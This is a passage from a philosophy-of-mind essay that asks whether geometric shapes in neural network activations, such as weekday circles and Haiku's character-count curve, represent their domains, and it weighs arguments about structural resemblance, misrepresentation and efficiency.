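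The weekday activations do well on all three tests. A probe can read the day from them, and changing the day in the circle's plane changes the model's answer. If the text names Monday but a researcher moves the activation to Thursday's position, the model answers as though the text had named Thursday, and the misrepresentation explains the error. But the activations would also pass these tests if each day had its own direction, perpendicular to the others. So there is a good case that the activations represent the days, but it doesn't depend on the circle.

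*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) applies similar criteria to a small network that judges whether things are the same or different. When the network gives a wrong answer because an internal state treats two different inputs as the same, it is natural to say that the state misrepresents them. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues, against Harding's account, that tying representation to a particular task makes explanations less general and that the criteria don't need to include misrepresentation.

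*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) is stricter. It requires later processing to be sensitive to what a state is about, not merely to its position among other states. This is hard to test in a language model because researchers change what an activation appears to be about by changing its position.

Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) are more optimistic. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, they argue that language models meet key conditions of informational, causal, structural and function-based theories. The weekday case suggests that a model can meet the informational conditions for a domain without meeting the structural ones. Williams likewise argues that researchers have to test sensitivity separately for each proposed relation.

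### The rival argument

An opponent of structural representation can accept the same shapes and argue that they have nothing to do with content:

1. Many different encodings would let a model behave in the same way.
2. Training tends to find a cheap one, which uses few dimensions or small weights.
3. The cheap encoding happens to resemble the domain.
4. The resemblance is therefore a by-product, and it explains neither the model's success nor what its activations represent.

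Good evidence supports the first two steps in small networks. Csordás and colleagues found two quite different codes in networks that repeated lists, and Tan and colleagues showed that a penalty on large weights can favour a circle over separate directions. The second step is less certain for language models. *Capsule Lens* (2026) describes the evidence for general hypotheses about network geometry as "suggestive yet partial", and says most accounts of how training changes the geometry lack sufficient support.

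Even if the first three steps are true, the conclusion requires an unstated premise, that resemblance to the domain can't be what makes an encoding efficient. Sometimes an encoding is efficient for other reasons. For example, placing numbers on a circle takes fewer dimensions than giving each number its own direction, whatever order the numbers are in, so the saving doesn't depend on resemblance.

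Other advantages exist only because similar activations stand for similar values. Shea describes several, with the honeybee's dance as one example. A single mechanism that turns the number of waggles into a flight distance is simpler than a separate mechanism for every distance. The single mechanism also works for new distances. If four waggles indicate nectar 400 metres away, bees will fly the right distance even if their ancestors never found nectar that far off.

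Resemblance also limits the errors that noise causes. Suppose noise causes a later layer of Haiku to read one of the 150 character counts as the next one along the curve. The count is then off by one character, which rarely changes whether the next word fits. If the counts were in random order along the same curve, the average error would be about 50 characters. The curve's length and number of dimensions would be unchanged, so the benefit comes entirely from the order.

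If weekdays are arranged on a circle in calendar order, mistaking a day for its neighbour gives an error of one day, compared with an average of two days if the order is random. But if the question has only one correct answer, both errors are equally wrong, so tolerance to noise is a poor explanation of how the circle would help with date arithmetic. That tolerance might help with ordinary text, where similar words often follow "Tuesday" and "Wednesday".

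Scrambling the values and retraining the later layers would separate label use from order use, and it would also test the rival argument. If the retrained model performs just as well with equally small weights, the resemblance was a by-product. If it performs worse or needs larger weights, the resemblance helped the original model perform well with small weights.

Even if a network could have used a different encoding, the one it does use may work because it resembles what it represents. Similarly, a traveller who finds the station with a map could have used a list of directions, but the map's accuracy still explains how the traveller got there.

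The rival argument is stronger when combined with doubts about premise 5. In Prieto and colleagues' autoencoders, the circle of months was useful because "December" partly activated "Christmas". The code was efficient because it matched the structure of the text, and it matched the calendar only because the text did.

Culcu (2025), in *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning*, reviewed five machine-learning papers to see whether researchers think networks discover structure or construct it. Culcu classified three papers as treating structure as a human construction and none as treating it as existing independently in nature. This is weak evidence about the field, because one person classified all the papers and chose them partly for being easy to follow. The review also concerns researchers' assumptions, so it doesn't help determine whether a particular circle explains a model's behaviour.

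### Three theses about shared structure

Debates about network geometry often combine three theses that need different evidence:

- **Necessity:** every representation shares structure with what it represents.
- **Sufficiency:** sharing structure with something is enough to represent it.
- **Explanation:** in some cases, sharing structure explains why a system succeeds.

The necessity thesis is hard to defend, since words and alarm calls represent things without resembling them. Townsend's small face networks are also evidence against it. They correctly identified an average of 97.6 percent of test images, although they arranged the ten people in unrelated ways. A defender could reply that each network matches a different structure among the faces, but would then have to identify those structures and show that the networks need them.

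A possible counterexample to the sufficiency thesis is a network that places the seven days in order on a perfect circle, but whose later layers use the positions only as labels for a look-up table. Scrambling the days and rewriting the table to match wouldn't change any of the network's answers. The activations represent the days, but their arrangement doesn't represent the order of the week.

According to Shea, if later layers respond in the same way to every point in a region of activation space, the region acts as a symbol, and its position relative to other regions doesn't matter. The plateaus that Gupta and colleagues found around each weekday look like such regions. But Shea adds that a network might use regions as labels for one purpose and their order for another. For example, each region might stand for a different person, while its position along some dimension represents how dominant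 that person is. So even if a network uses a look-up table for dates, it might still use the order of the days in other tasks.

Townsend's colour networks are a real example of structure that a network doesn't use. Their average activations for hue, lightness and saturation matched the standard arrangement of colours, with correlations of 0.89 to 0.97, although training had rewarded only correct classification. Networks trained to classify different aspects of the same colours arranged them differently, so the match wasn't just a copy of the input.

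Townsend argues that theories assigning content only to separate clusters leave out this consistent structure, and concludes that the results support structural resemblance. But Townsend also accepts that the networks don't explicitly use the relations between categories, and calls this "unexploited content", a term from Cummins.

Morgan adds that plants have structural representations too, so having one isn't a distinctive sign of a mind. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) is closer to the sufficiency thesis, since it treats correspondence as basic and describes a model's representations as capturing the semantic content of its data.

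That view faces the problem of error raised by the frog's cell that fires at both flies and pellets. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called it the disjunction problem, as Landau and Keren explain. Similarity to other states doesn't solve it, because the cell's firing has the same position in the brain's geometry whether it represents "fly" or "fly or pellet".

A network could also contain the right shape by accident. Suppose an untrained network's random weights happen to place the days in calendar order around a circle. If no later layer uses the circle, premises 3 and 4 fail, and the circle would not represent the week according to theories that require use.

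A network whose random weights happen to match a trained model's exactly is a harder case. It would give the same answers by the same steps, so premise 3 would hold for both or for neither. Landau and Keren discuss a similar case, Donald Davidson's Swampman, an exact copy of a person that lightning creates by chance in a swamp. Shea accepts that Swampman has no settled content at first, but thinks he could acquire it by learning from feedback. On Shea's view, measuring the activations can't by itself establish premise 4, because what counts as success depends partly on the system's history. On a functional-role theory, the trained network and its accidental copy would have the same content from the start.

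The explanation thesis is the most modest, because one good example is enough to support it. The activations in that example don't have to look like the domain when plotted. On the tripled weekday circle, distances between days don't match the calendar, but the same turn always leads from one day to the next. If a model's later layers used that turn to add days, the match between turns and days would explain the model's success as well as it would on a calendar circle.

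A natural limit on examples like this is to require one rule that works for the whole family of states. Without that limit, every possible arrangement might seem to qualify, since a reader could compensate for any scramble. Shea considers a general version of this worry, that any process could count as any computation if we assigned suitable contents to its states. The tripled circle meets the one-rule requirement. With an arbitrary scramble, the reader would need a separate correction for each day before it could use a common rule. Any match that explained the reader's success would then be in the corrected activations, not in the original circle.

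Haiku's character count is the best evidence from a language model for the explanation thesis, because the comparison with the line width depends on the order of the counts. A stronger test would follow Gładziejewski and Miłkowski's proposal for the rat's inner map. Researchers would distort the curve by different amounts while keeping all the counts distinguishable, then check whether line breaks get worse in proportion.
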